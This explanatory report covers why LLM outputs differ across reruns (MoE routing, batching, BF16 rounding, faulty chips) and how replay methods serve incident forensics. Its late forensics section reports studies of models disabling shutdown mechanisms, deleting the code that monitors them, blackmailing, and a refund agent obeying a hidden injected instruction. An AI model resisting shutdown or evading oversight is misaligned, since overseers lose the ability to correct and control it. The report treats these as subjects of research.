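The router gives every expert a score and keeps the $K$ highest. The layer's output is a weighted sum of what those experts compute:

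$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } K} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is its weight, which comes from applying the softmax to the selected scores. Suppose $K$ is 2 and three experts score 2.1, 1.502 and 1.501. The router picks the first and second, but if rounding raises the third score to 1.503, it picks the first and third. The scores have barely changed, but one of the two terms in the sum now comes from a different network.

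In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often expert routing differs between two programs running the same weights. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems in SGLang, then fed the recorded text through Megatron, a program for training models. About 10% of routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

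The token probabilities also differed more between the two programs than they did for Qwen3-8B, a model without experts. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B. When the researchers made Megatron use the experts that SGLang had chosen, the divergence fell to 0.00075. Routing therefore seems to account for most of the extra difference. SGLang and Megatron use different kernels throughout, so two runs on one server should disagree less often than these two programs did.

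Exact repetition can still be rare on a single system. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports a rerun of 50 long outputs from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a mixture-of-experts model, with default kernels. Only one matched the original token for token, though 41 led to the same verdict. With batch-invariant kernels, Llama-3.1-70B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, reproduced 50 out of 50. The two tests differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap is due to expert routing.

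Routing could also let the content of other users' requests affect the calculation, though Cankaya saw no sign of this. The text in the batch determines how many tokens each expert receives, and so the shape of the matrices it multiplies.

### Ronan's decomposition

Ronan (2026), in *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From*, tried to measure several of these sources separately. Ronan first ran an exploratory study of Qwen3-1.7B on a vLLM server with a GB300, a recent NVIDIA Blackwell GPU. The model answered the same set of exam questions twice without a server restart, using greedy decoding both times. Only 32.0% of the outputs were identical byte for byte. For 91.7% of the questions, the two answers were either both right or both wrong.

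The second study tested a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-4B, using 2,244 questions and four kinds of Blackwell GPU. Ronan ran vLLM directly, without the web server, on a fixed list of requests and with fixed limits on how many vLLM could process at once. He then changed one condition at a time. The last two rows of the table come from a separate test of the web server.

| Condition | Graded answers that changed |
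|---|---|
| Restart, same order, compile cache kept: GB300, RTX PRO 6000 and GB10 | 0–0.013% |
| The same restart on an RTX 5080 | 2.7% |
| Requests in a different order | 3.7–4.6% |
| Compile cache emptied | up to 4.7% |
| Different type of GPU | 3.8–5.0% |
| Newly started web servers, 96 requests at a time | 4.7–6.1% |
| The web server, one request at a time | 0 (every text identical) |

The first row shows that a server can reproduce its results almost perfectly when its state stays the same. The last two rows show why this is uncommon in practice. When 96 requests arrive together, small differences in timing change which of them share a batch. Ronan attributes most of the noise in the first study to these changes in batching.

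The RTX 5080 is an exception that the other conditions don't explain. Rane also found that restarts alone changed 1.38% of graded answers on a similar consumer card, the RTX 5070 Ti. In those runs the server interrupted requests almost 2,000 times, which changes the batches. Something similar may have happened on the RTX 5080, but Ronan's figures aren't enough to tell.

Changing the request order, the compile cache or the GPU had effects of about the same size. One plausible reason is that many answers contain a near-tie between tokens, and any change in rounding can change which token the model picks. If so, the share of answers that change is weak evidence about the cause. An investigator who finds that 4% of a service's answers have changed can't tell from that number whether the provider moved to new GPUs or received its requests in a different order.

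Ronan also tried vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The RTX PRO 6000, GB10 and RTX 5080 then produced byte-identical outputs across repeated runs and across the three GPUs, which share one table of tuned kernel settings. The GB300 matched none of them, and its outputs still depended on the state of the compile cache. Rane's perfect result with batch-invariant kernels therefore doesn't hold on every GPU, and fixing the order of addition across batches doesn't guarantee that two servers have compiled the same code.

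Some of the variation came from outside the GPU. One of the automatic graders in Ronan's first study filled in missing settings with random numbers, so it could give different verdicts on the same text.

### Faulty chips

All of the differences described so far can arise on hardware that works correctly, but occasionally a chip returns a wrong result. Meta (2025) calls it silent data corruption when hardware miscalculates without leaving a detectable trace, often because of a defect in the silicon. GPUs have protection against errors, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that faults in unprotected circuits can still get through.

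Such faults are rare for any one chip but matter in a large fleet. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, summarising Meta's research, gives a rate of about one fault per thousand devices. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption. Most of the evidence comes from training, where thousands of GPUs run one job for weeks and a single bad value can spread to the whole model. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) inserted faults deliberately and found that an error in one place could disrupt training.

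If a chip defect flips the highest exponent bit of the number 1 in BF16, the result is infinity, which is an obvious error. If the defect flips the lowest fraction bit instead, the result is 1.0078, which ordinary rounding could also have produced. An investigator may therefore be unable to tell from a single wrong number whether the chip was faulty.

Cankaya ran the same calculation on A100s from two cloud companies and got identical bits, so manufacturing differences between healthy cards don't explain the variation in the earlier experiments. If the kernels contain no atomic additions, an investigator holds the serving state constant, and one card's output still differs from that of several others of the same model, a fault is a serious possibility.

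This comparison works only if the original card is available and the fault recurs. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 GPUs with silent faults from a large production cluster. In their experience, the small synthetic tests that companies normally use to find such GPUs miss more than 60% of them. A card that passes these tests after an incident may still have caused it.

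## How a rounding difference becomes a different answer or action

Changes in batching, caching or hardware alter a model's logits at almost every token, but usually by so little that the software picks the same token. Whether the output changes depends on how close the alternatives are at that point.

### When the highest-scoring token changes

Under greedy decoding, a disturbance matters only if another token overtakes the one with the highest logit. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition. Suppose token $a$ has the highest logit in one run, $z_a$, and another token $b$ has the logit $z_b$. In a second run, the two logits differ from these values by $e_a$ and $e_b$. Then $b$ overtakes $a$ if and only if

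$$e_b - e_a > z_a - z_b$$

The right side is $a$'s original lead over $b$, and the left side is how much $b$ gains on $a$. In the refund example, the lookup has a logit of 2.5 and escalation has 1.35, so the lookup leads by 1.15. If rounding raises both logits by 0.6, the lookup still wins. If it lowers the lookup's logit by 0.6 and raises escalation's by 0.6, escalation gains 1.2 and overtakes the lookup. The choice can't change as long as every logit moves by less than half the lead.

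Rounding rarely changes logits by much, so most changes in the chosen token happen when the top token's lead is very small. BF16 makes small leads common because it can't represent fine differences between large numbers. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. Suppose two tokens have logits of 18.06 and 18.02 before the final rounding. Both round to 18, so the software breaks the tie by a fixed rule, typically choosing the token with the lower vocabulary number. If a different order of addition gives 18.07 instead of 18.06, that logit rounds to 18.125 and the software chooses its token without needing a tie-break.

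Yuan and colleagues give an example from two greedy runs on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, the two words were practically tied, with "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so in the first run the logit for "know" was higher by ln(49.75/43.91), or 0.125. This gap is one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

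*Vega-Fafnir* reports how common such near-ties are in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The baseline generated up to 128 tokens greedily, one at a time, and repeating it changed none of 60 outputs. Checking four guessed tokens at once, padding the prompt, and processing four prompts as a batch should in theory give the same text, but each changed between 60% and 69% of 150 outputs. In the baseline, the top two logits were within 0.25 of each other at 8.1% of tokens, or about ten times per answer. In all 296 cases where a method diverged from the baseline, the top two logits were at most 0.375 apart at the first differing token, and in 39% of cases they were exactly tied.

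The size of the lead predicts a flip much better than the size of the rounding error inside the model. Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 100 maths problems in BF16 and again in FP16. The error that built up through its 22 layers was about the same whether or not the outputs diverged. But the median lead was about 0.00001 where they diverged and 5.9 at comparable points in outputs that agreed. Changing the number format disturbs the calculation differently from changing the batch, but the condition for a flip is the same.

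An investigator could therefore use a log of the top two logits at each token to find where a re-run is likely to diverge. In one test in *Vega-Fafnir*, at least one of five alternative calculations changed the top token at 71 of 5,253 positions. If you pick one of those positions and one unaffected position at random, the affected one has the smaller gap between its top two logits about 99% of the time.

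A log from a single run can't show which token would win in another run. *Tree Speculative Decoding with In-Call KV Repair on a Commercial Static-Graph NPU* (2026) reports a case on an AI accelerator that is not a GPU, in which two mathematically equivalent calculations produced different winning tokens, each with a lead of 0.0625.

### When the software samples with a recorded seed

With seeded sampling, both runs use the same random draw, but rounding can shift the boundaries between the tokens' ranges. In the refund example at temperature 1, the lookup's range runs from 0 to 0.637, so a draw of 0.635 selects it. If rounding lowers the lookup's logit from 2.5 to 2.48, its range ends at 0.632, and the same draw selects escalation.

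Under greedy decoding, a disturbance of 0.02 would not have overturned a lead of 1.15. With sampling, it changes the token whenever the draw falls in one of the narrow strips that the boundaries moved across, which add up to about 0.7% of the line in this example. Greedy decoding is therefore at risk mainly when the top tokens are nearly tied, while seeded sampling has a small risk at every token where the probability is spread over several candidates.

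Fu and colleagues measured how much token probabilities varied between runs. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion weights in BF16 on NVIDIA's A100, RTX A6000 and H200 and on Huawei's Ascend 910. They ran each of ten exam questions 50 times, alongside different questions, in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They compared probabilities only up to the first token where any run diverged, so that the preceding text was always the same.

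For about 90% of the ten most likely tokens at each step, the highest and lowest probabilities across the 50 runs were less than 0.01% apart. For roughly 1%, the difference reached 5%. Most of the ten candidates had probabilities close to zero, which barely varied, so the small difference for most tokens is misleading. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more. The pattern was similar on all four chips and in a separate test of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion weights.

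The logits themselves varied by about the same amount at every probability. The difference comes from the softmax. If one logit changes by a small amount $\Delta z$, the probability $p$ of its token changes by approximately

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta z$$

A change of 0.1 in a token's logit moves a probability of 0.5 by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.1 percentage points. Tokens that complete a word tend to have probabilities close to 1, so rounding is unlikely to change them.

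The effect of batch size on the variation is less clear. Fu and colleagues changed the other prompts in the batch and found more variation in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues instead changed the number and type of GPUs, and found slightly more variation in smaller batches. An investigator shouldn't assume that a server gives more repeatable answers when it has few requests to batch together.

### Why long outputs rarely match

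A small risk at each token adds up over a long answer. Suppose each token has a probability $q$ of flipping, independently of the others. The first token matches with probability $1-q$, the first two with probability $(1-q)^2$, and all $n$ tokens with probability

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ tokens match}) = (1-q)^n$$

| Tokens in the output | Chance of a full match, q = 0.0001 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
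| 100 | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.005% |

With one flip per 10,000 tokens, a short chatbot reply will almost certainly match, but a reasoning model's 10,000-token answer probably won't.

The formula is only a rough guide, because $q$ isn't constant. The 1,000 answers in the Feynman test had no flips in the first 102 tokens, and then eight of them diverged at the same token. The risk also depends on the type of question. In *Vega-Fafnir*'s test of checking guessed tokens, 41% of outputs for maths problems diverged, compared with 81% for easy science questions. The science answers also contained almost twice as many near-ties.

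Flips aren't independent either. For 60 general-knowledge and sentence-completion prompts, *Vega-Fafnir* reports both the number of flips along the baseline text and the share of outputs that diverged. There were 147 flips in 7,552 tokens, a rate of 1.9%. At that rate, the formula predicts that about 92% of the outputs would diverge, but only 80% did. The most likely reason is that some prompts had several flips and others had none. A single flip is enough to prevent an exact match, so clustered flips leave more outputs unchanged than evenly spread ones.

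The same effect can be larger in long outputs. If $q$ were 0.0002 for half of all prompts and 0 for the other half, the average would still be 0.0001, but 57% of outputs would match after 10,000 tokens, compared with 37% under the simple formula.

The formula also assumes that the arithmetic differs between the two runs. If it repeats exactly, $q$ is zero at any length.

### Effects on accuracy and answer length

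In June 2025, Yuan and colleagues published one of the first systematic measurements of how these flips affect whole answers. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). For BF16, the table shows the standard deviation across these configurations, which measures how far a typical result lies from the average. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition maths problems, and MATH500 is a set of 500 maths problems.

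| Model | Accuracy, AIME'24 (points) | Accuracy, MATH500 (points) | Answer length, AIME'24 (tokens) | Answer length, MATH500 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 | 2,774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 9,349 | 4,015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 211 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 119 | 124 |

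The first figure, 9.15 points, is the source of the paper's widely quoted "up to 9% variation in accuracy". AIME'24 has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each, so the variation amounts to fewer than three questions. When the researchers repeated the test in FP32, accuracy didn't vary for any of the four models, which is strong evidence that rounding caused the variation.

Reasoning models are affected most, for two reasons. They write much longer answers, which gives flips more chances to occur, and Yuan and colleagues found that the models' top two tokens are often almost equally probable. On AIME'24, both reasoning models diverged on every problem, at token 46 on average for one and token 67 for the other, with thousands of tokens still to come. However, the gap in answer length is partly due to the test's design, which allowed the reasoning models up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

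In September 2026, Du and colleagues also reported that outputs diverge often, especially those of reasoning models. Switching between BF16 and FP16 changed 49% to 100% of outputs, depending on the model and test. Outputs from models trained for reasoning matched across the two formats 10 to 15 percentage points less often than those from comparable models without that training.

The 9-point swing in accuracy on AIME'24 did not generalize to Rane's test of 3,380 questions, where total accuracy barely changed. The swing was probably due in large part to AIME'24's small number of questions. All of these experiments used small models, so their rates may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

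### When a different word becomes a different action

Most flips change only the wording. In *Vega-Fafnir*, one explanation continued "the time when the speed is" in one run and "the time when the speed changes" in another. Of 192 pairs of multiple-choice answers whose text differed but which both named an option, only two pairs named different options. Du and colleagues found something similar for programs written by Qwen2.5-3B. Only 26.2% of the texts were identical in BF16 and FP16, but for 97.6% of the problems, the two versions either both passed or both failed their tests.

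A near-tie often means that two words fit equally well, and the rest of the prompt still points to the same answer. But a flip can do harm when the token is a digit, because a different digit can change the result of a calculation or the amount of a payment. Du and colleagues also found that digits were eight times over-represented among the tokens that flipped.

In an agent, the surrounding software also treats some of the tokens as instructions. Hydari and Iqbal describe this as a second loop around token generation, in which the software turns the finished text into an action, carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. A flipped token in a tool's name therefore changes both what the agent does and the model's next input.

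Suppose their refund agent is about to name a tool, and the logits of the two candidates are one BF16 step apart. The logits and tool results below are invented.

| Stage | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for lookup and escalation | 18.125 and 18.0 | 18.0 and 18.125 |
| Tool call | Look up order A173 | Escalate the refund dispute |
| Tool result | The customer's parcel is back at the warehouse | A new case is open and the order is locked |
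| Next action | Pay the refund | Tell the customer to wait for a human |
| Database afterwards | Refund paid | No refund, order locked |

The rounding difference directly affects only the first row. From the third row onwards, the model's input differs between the two runs, so even perfectly repeatable arithmetic would not make them match again. Both runs could still end in a refund if the human who takes the case looks up the order and pays it, but the delay that a customer might complain about would occur in only one of them.

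*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of an agent based on Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, on the same task from SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software problems. The task was to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites. Both runs produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

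The first run then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and completed the task. The runs diverged before the agent had used any tool, so a changed tool result can't have caused the divergence. Nobody reran the task with only the 94th token changed, so later flips may also have contributed to the different outcomes.

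Runs typically split early in these experiments. With the same agent software, half of all pairs of Qwen3-32B runs had diverged by token 32 at temperature zero, compared with token 9 at the model's recommended temperature of 0.6. Both points are within the first 1% of a run. Turning off random sampling delayed the typical split by only 23 tokens, so almost all of the agent's work still came after it. In Patodiya's cache experiments, changing only how the server reused earlier text also changed whole trajectories.

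Qi and colleagues found that rearranging the batch changed about 1% of function calls. If that rate applied independently to each call, the same compounding formula would give an agent making 50 calls about a 60% chance of making them all the same way in a rerun.

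## What re-running a model can show after an incident

Suppose an agent has paid a refund it should have refused, and an investigator has its log. Re-running the model might help confirm that the log is genuine, show which part of the system failed, or estimate how likely the failure is to happen again. No single replay method does all three, and GPU variation affects each method differently.

### Fresh re-runs

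A fresh re-run requires the model's complete input, exact version, sampling settings and seed. An exact match may also require the original serving state. Rounding affects this method the most because, once it changes one token, the model continues from a different text.

If a re-run reproduces a 1,000-token answer word for word, the recorded input, model and settings very probably produced the original. A match on a one-word answer such as "approved" proves little, because many other models and prompts would give the same answer. A mismatch is harder to interpret, since the cause could be sampling, rounding, a changed web page, a new model version or an edited log.

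In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues measured how often agent failures recur. They gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems and collected 536 failures. They then restarted each failed task three times, using the same DeepSeek model at temperature zero. A re-run counted as a reproduction only if another language model judged that the same kind of failure had happened at the same point.

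About 68% of the re-runs reproduced the failure. In 41% of cases, all three re-runs did. If every failure had an independent 68% chance of recurring each time, all three re-runs would reproduce it in only about 31% of cases, so some failures are much more repeatable than others. The agents used live web services, so rounding can't account for all the variation.

Luan and colleagues also re-ran 54 successful tasks three times each, and 85 of the 162 re-runs failed. So when a failed task succeeds on a re-run, an investigator can't conclude that someone has fixed the fault. In one case, an agent had failed to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. A re-run gave the accepted answer, 30%, but the agent still didn't have the weather records it needed and acknowledged that it had relied on general historical patterns.

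### When the behaviour doesn't recur

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent re-runs all miss it is

$$P(\text{no recurrence}) = (1-p)^n$$

| True rate of the behaviour | Chance of none in 100 re-runs | Chance of none in 300 | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | practically zero | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 2,995 |
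| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 29,956 |

A behaviour with a 1% rate is therefore absent from 100 re-runs more than a third of the time. The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate when the behaviour does not recur. For 300 re-runs, setting $(1-p)^{300}$ equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of about 1%. For $n$ re-runs, the bound is approximately $3/n$.

Even if re-runs put a 1% upper bound on the probability of a failure, the incident could still have happened, so failing to reproduce it does not show that its log is false. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and each has a one in 100,000 chance of going wrong in a particular way. The service would produce about ten such incidents a day, but an investigator who re-ran one of those requests 300 times would have a 99.7% chance of not seeing the failure.

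Failing to reproduce an incident can still be informative if someone has claimed a high rate. If a customer says that an assistant reveals private data in one conversation out of ten, 100 re-runs without a leak are very hard to explain by chance. Either the claimed rate is wrong or the re-runs differ from the original conversations in some way that matters. For example, the provider may have updated the model since then, in which case the re-runs test only the new version.

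The formula also assumes that the re-runs are independent. Under greedy decoding on an otherwise idle server, they may all repeat the same calculation, in which case 300 runs amount to a single observation. Patodiya's 800 re-runs with prefix caching off all matched, for example. To estimate a rate, an investigator should sample at the original temperature or, if the original system used greedy decoding, vary the batch and cache as they would vary in normal service.

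Ordinary re-running is impractical for very rare behaviours. If an investigator suspects a training update and has the model from before and after it, they can use the method in Goodfire's *Model diff amplification*, which exaggerates the difference between the two models' logits and samples from the result. According to Goodfire, this can take far fewer runs to reveal a behaviour that normally occurs once in a million samples. The method helps to show what the update made more likely, but it doesn't measure how often a behaviour occurs in the deployed model, because the samples come from an exaggerated version of it.

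### Forced replay

Forced replay always continues from the recorded token, so a flipped token can't change the rest of the text. Rounding still shifts the probabilities a little, and some shift is likely even on the original GPU, because the server can process the whole recorded answer in parallel instead of one token at a time.

The investigator needs the same model version, the complete input, the sampling settings and the output tokens. The output text alone may not be enough, because the tokenizer can split it into different tokens from those the model generated. The server must also be able to report probabilities for text the investigator supplies.

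The earlier refund example shows why the settings matter. At temperature 1, the model denies the refund 1.9% of the time, so a denial in the log would be unusual but plausible. At temperature 0.5, the figure is about 0.1%. Under greedy decoding, the model would deny the refund only if numerical differences reversed a logit gap of 3.5, which is far more than rounding normally changes. If forced replay finds a gap that large, the recorded input, settings, model version or output is probably wrong, or the hardware was faulty. For smaller gaps, investigators need a rule for how much numerical difference to tolerate.

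A good fit doesn't prove that the log is genuine. Someone could generate a different answer with the same model and paste it into the log, and that answer would also fit well under forced replay.

Forced replay also can't measure how often a behaviour occurs, because it gives the probability of one exact wording. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and the model gave each a probability of 90%. The probability of the whole answer is $0.9^{1000}$, or about 1 in $10^{46}$, even though every token was the most likely choice. The model could have expressed the same decision in a vast number of other ways. To estimate how often it makes that decision, the investigator has to generate new outputs and count how many contain it.

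### Recorded-output replay

Recorded-output replay comes from ordinary software debugging. As *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) explains, a recorder logs a program's unpredictable inputs and supplies them again at the same points when the program runs again. For an agent, those inputs include every model response and tool result, as well as values such as the current time.

GPU variation does not affect the recorded part, since no model runs. The main danger is an incomplete record. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that files each model response under a hash, a short code computed from the entire request. If the surrounding software builds a different request during replay, the hash no longer matches. The system's strict mode also detects when a program has read the clock instead of using a recorded value.

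An incomplete record can keep a replay from finishing. When Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested NovaFabric, no replay called a live model in any of ten scenarios, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion. NovaFabric correctly substituted the model's saved responses but didn't substitute the tools' responses, so the replayed agents called the live tools again.

With a complete record, this method works well for finding faults in the software around the model. In one test case in *Chronicle*, a trading agent receives a request worth about $1,000, but its tool reads the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. A developer can run a corrected version of the tool on the model's recorded output and check that it blocks the sale.

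Tests of this kind failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code in all six of *Chronicle*'s incidents. A replay that also used the tool's recorded result gave the same result for both versions, because it never ran the tool. The researchers wrote the incidents and the tests together and used a simulated model, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would catch real faults.

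The replay reproduces what happened but does not explain why the model made its choice. If the log contains the instruction to sell, the replay will issue it again every time, whether the model misread its input, was manipulated or produced the instruction through an unlucky random draw.

For the same reason, this method can't authenticate a log. A forged model response replays just as a genuine one does. *Proof of Execution* (2026) similarly says that its replay guarantee covers consistency with the recorded context, not the state of the outside world. Digital signatures can reveal that someone edited a record after it was sealed. But Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it.

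### Changing one step and comparing the outcomes

Researchers investigate why a model made a choice by combining recorded-output replay with resampling. They replay the log up to a chosen step, let the model continue live from there many times, and count the outcomes. Then they change something at that step and repeat the process. Suppose the refund agent read an email containing a hidden instruction to pay. If it pays in 40 of 100 continuations with the instruction and 2 of 100 without it, the instruction makes payment more likely.

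Re-running a model from a chosen step requires the complete record up to that step, plus working tools and an environment in the state they were in then. Khatchadourian points out that a fixed list of recorded tool responses isn't enough, because a model that takes a different path may make different tool calls.

To test how much the recorded part helps, Luan and colleagues replayed the recording of each failed run up to the step where the failure occurred, then let the agents continue live. This reproduced the failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for full re-runs. All three attempts reproduced it in 52% of cases, compared with 41%. The gain in single attempts was 9.8 percentage points when the recorded part was two or three steps long, as it was for most failures, and 25.7 points when it was nine or more steps long.

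The live part of the replay remained unpredictable. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the agent's original request but rejected the same request during the replay with a "too many requests" error. The automatic judge also missed some reproductions, so the true reproduction rates may be slightly higher.

Numerical noise matters less in this kind of experiment than in an exact replay, because neither version needs to match the original token for token. If both versions run on the same servers during the same period, rounding affects both. But if the investigator runs one version on Monday and the other on Friday, a software update in between could look like an effect of the hidden instruction. The investigator can avoid this by alternating between the two versions.

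Smaller effects take more runs to detect. An investigator needs about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 35% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 runs of each.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

In a long log, it may not be obvious which step to change. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool for finding it. The tool can replace an action or a tool result, edit the earlier conversation, switch to another model, or ask the same model to make the same decision again. It then runs the agent forward repeatedly and measures how the rate of bad outcomes changes. Another approach is to have a language model read the log and pick out the faulty step, but Shah reports that the best accuracy for this on a public benchmark is only about 14%.

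Redrawing a step makes the agent take all its later decisions again, so a harmless step can seem to matter. For example, an agent might look up an order, decide to refund it, issue the refund and then write a confirmation. Redrawing the lookup gives the agent another chance to decide against the refund. Shah's solution is to choose the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference. Redrawing the decision can prevent the refund, which has already been issued by the time the agent writes the confirmation.

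Some failures happen only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose a run failed this way, and each step has an independent 30% chance of going wrong when redrawn. Redrawing from the first step onwards reduces the rate of bad outcomes from 100% to 9%. Keeping the first mistake and redrawing only the second step reduces it to 30%. These falls of 91 and 70 percentage points add up to 161, so they can't both be shares of a total fall of 91.

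To divide the blame, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among contributors. It averages the effect of keeping each recorded mistake over the possible orders of adding them. Keeping one mistake while redrawing the other step raises the rate from 9% to 30%, and keeping both raises it from 30% to 100%. Each step is responsible for the first increase in one order and the second increase in the other, so its share is

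$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.30-0.09)+(1.00-0.30)\right]=0.455$$

Shah tested the tool on simulated processes with known causes. In one test, the failure depended on two of three steps. The tool assigned those two steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and the irrelevant step approximately zero. The total was 0.909, and the correct value was 0.91. In another three-step test, the tool correctly identified the one decisive step. These results show that the calculations work in simple cases, but real agents have longer histories, and Shah's demonstrations used simulated tools without real side effects.

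The tool reports an action-match rate, which indicates how often the replayed model takes the recorded actions, rather than assuming that the model will repeat itself. Shah gives no figures for this rate on commercial services, so the paper doesn't show how faithful such replays usually are. Shah reports that a local model with a fixed seed replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time. Exact replay isn't guaranteed on every system, since Qi and colleagues got two or three different outputs under similar conditions with certain attention kernels.

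### Was it misbehaviour or a mistake?

The same experiments can test explanations for a model's behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of an AI company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. A filter that asks for approval before deletions might be enough if the model was trying to make the program faster, but a model that was deliberately avoiding oversight might find a way around the filter. The article calls this kind of investigation model forensics. It defines a harmful action as misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm.

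The article lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only a particular tool, but used another when that tool was broken. The violation looked deliberate, but it disappeared when the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed. In another, removing one instruction about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals reduced Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

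Shutdown experiments are the best-known example. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that models sometimes disable a shutdown mechanism while working on a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model seemed to prioritise finishing the task, and the behaviour disappeared when the prompt clearly stated that allowing shutdown took priority.

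Clarifying the prompt doesn't stop shutdown resistance in every model. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes a prompt telling models that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but often did not end it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, also reports large differences between models. The explanation for Gemini therefore can't be applied to another model without testing it again.

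In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson show how an investigator might separate several possible motives for a model's action. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its largest client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the investors. The researchers then changed the documents.

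| Change to the files or the recipient | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Surveillance replaced with routine content | 0% |
| Ethical concerns removed | 35% |
| Several possible reasons removed together | about 3% |
| Email addressed to the company's board | 88% |
| Email addressed to a regulator | 23% |
| Email addressed to landlords | 11% |

Ethical concerns had the largest single effect, but they weren't the reason the model mentioned most often. A regulator could act on the information but received fewer warnings than people with money at stake, which also counts against a purely ethical explanation. Reading the model's reasoning suggested explanations that could be tested by changing the documents.

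Aditya and Gerson caution that it is hard to know exactly what a changed prompt changes, and more runs of these experiments can't fix that. Removing the ethical concerns may also make the file seem less urgent. If a clearer instruction stops a model from resisting shutdown, ambiguity contributed to the behaviour, but that doesn't rule out other motives. A model that strongly prefers to finish its task might also obey a sufficiently clear order.

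*Model Incrimination* turns this approach into a two-step procedure and provides six test environments for practising it. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an investigator applying it to a real incident would need at least the full message history and a copy of the agent's files as they were at the time. Even those may not be enough if the agent used live services. The article suggests having a language model simulate the missing tool results, but the investigated model might have reacted differently to the real ones.

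### The same request can leave different traces

Investigators can sometimes examine the files that an agent left on a computer instead of running the model, but nondeterminism affects those files too. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the digital forensics researchers Gruber and Hilgert studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run programs, manage files and send messages. They installed it in a virtual machine, gave it a series of tasks, copied the disk after each one and compared the copies.

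When asked for a reminder, the assistant sometimes created a cron job, which is a scheduled task, and sometimes wrote the reminder in HEARTBEAT.md, a file it checks periodically. An examiner who looked only for a cron job might wrongly conclude that nobody had asked for a reminder.

Gruber and Hilgert attribute the two kinds of reminder to the context the model received, so this example is not evidence that GPU rounding changed the assistant's choice. They fixed every variable they could control but still couldn't make OpenClaw behave identically each time.

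Configuration files, stored credentials and folder layout were the same across runs, but the model's reasoning, its sequence of tool calls and the notes it wrote to its own memory varied. A missing configuration file is therefore more suspicious than a missing note.

The assistant also saved the arguments and results of its tool calls in a session transcript, so an examiner could often see which form of reminder it had chosen without having to re-run the model. Its reasoning was harder to recover, because some model providers return only a summary of it. OpenClaw doesn't save the full prompt as the model received it, so a later re-run may start from a different input even if the user's request survives.

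### What different investigators can establish

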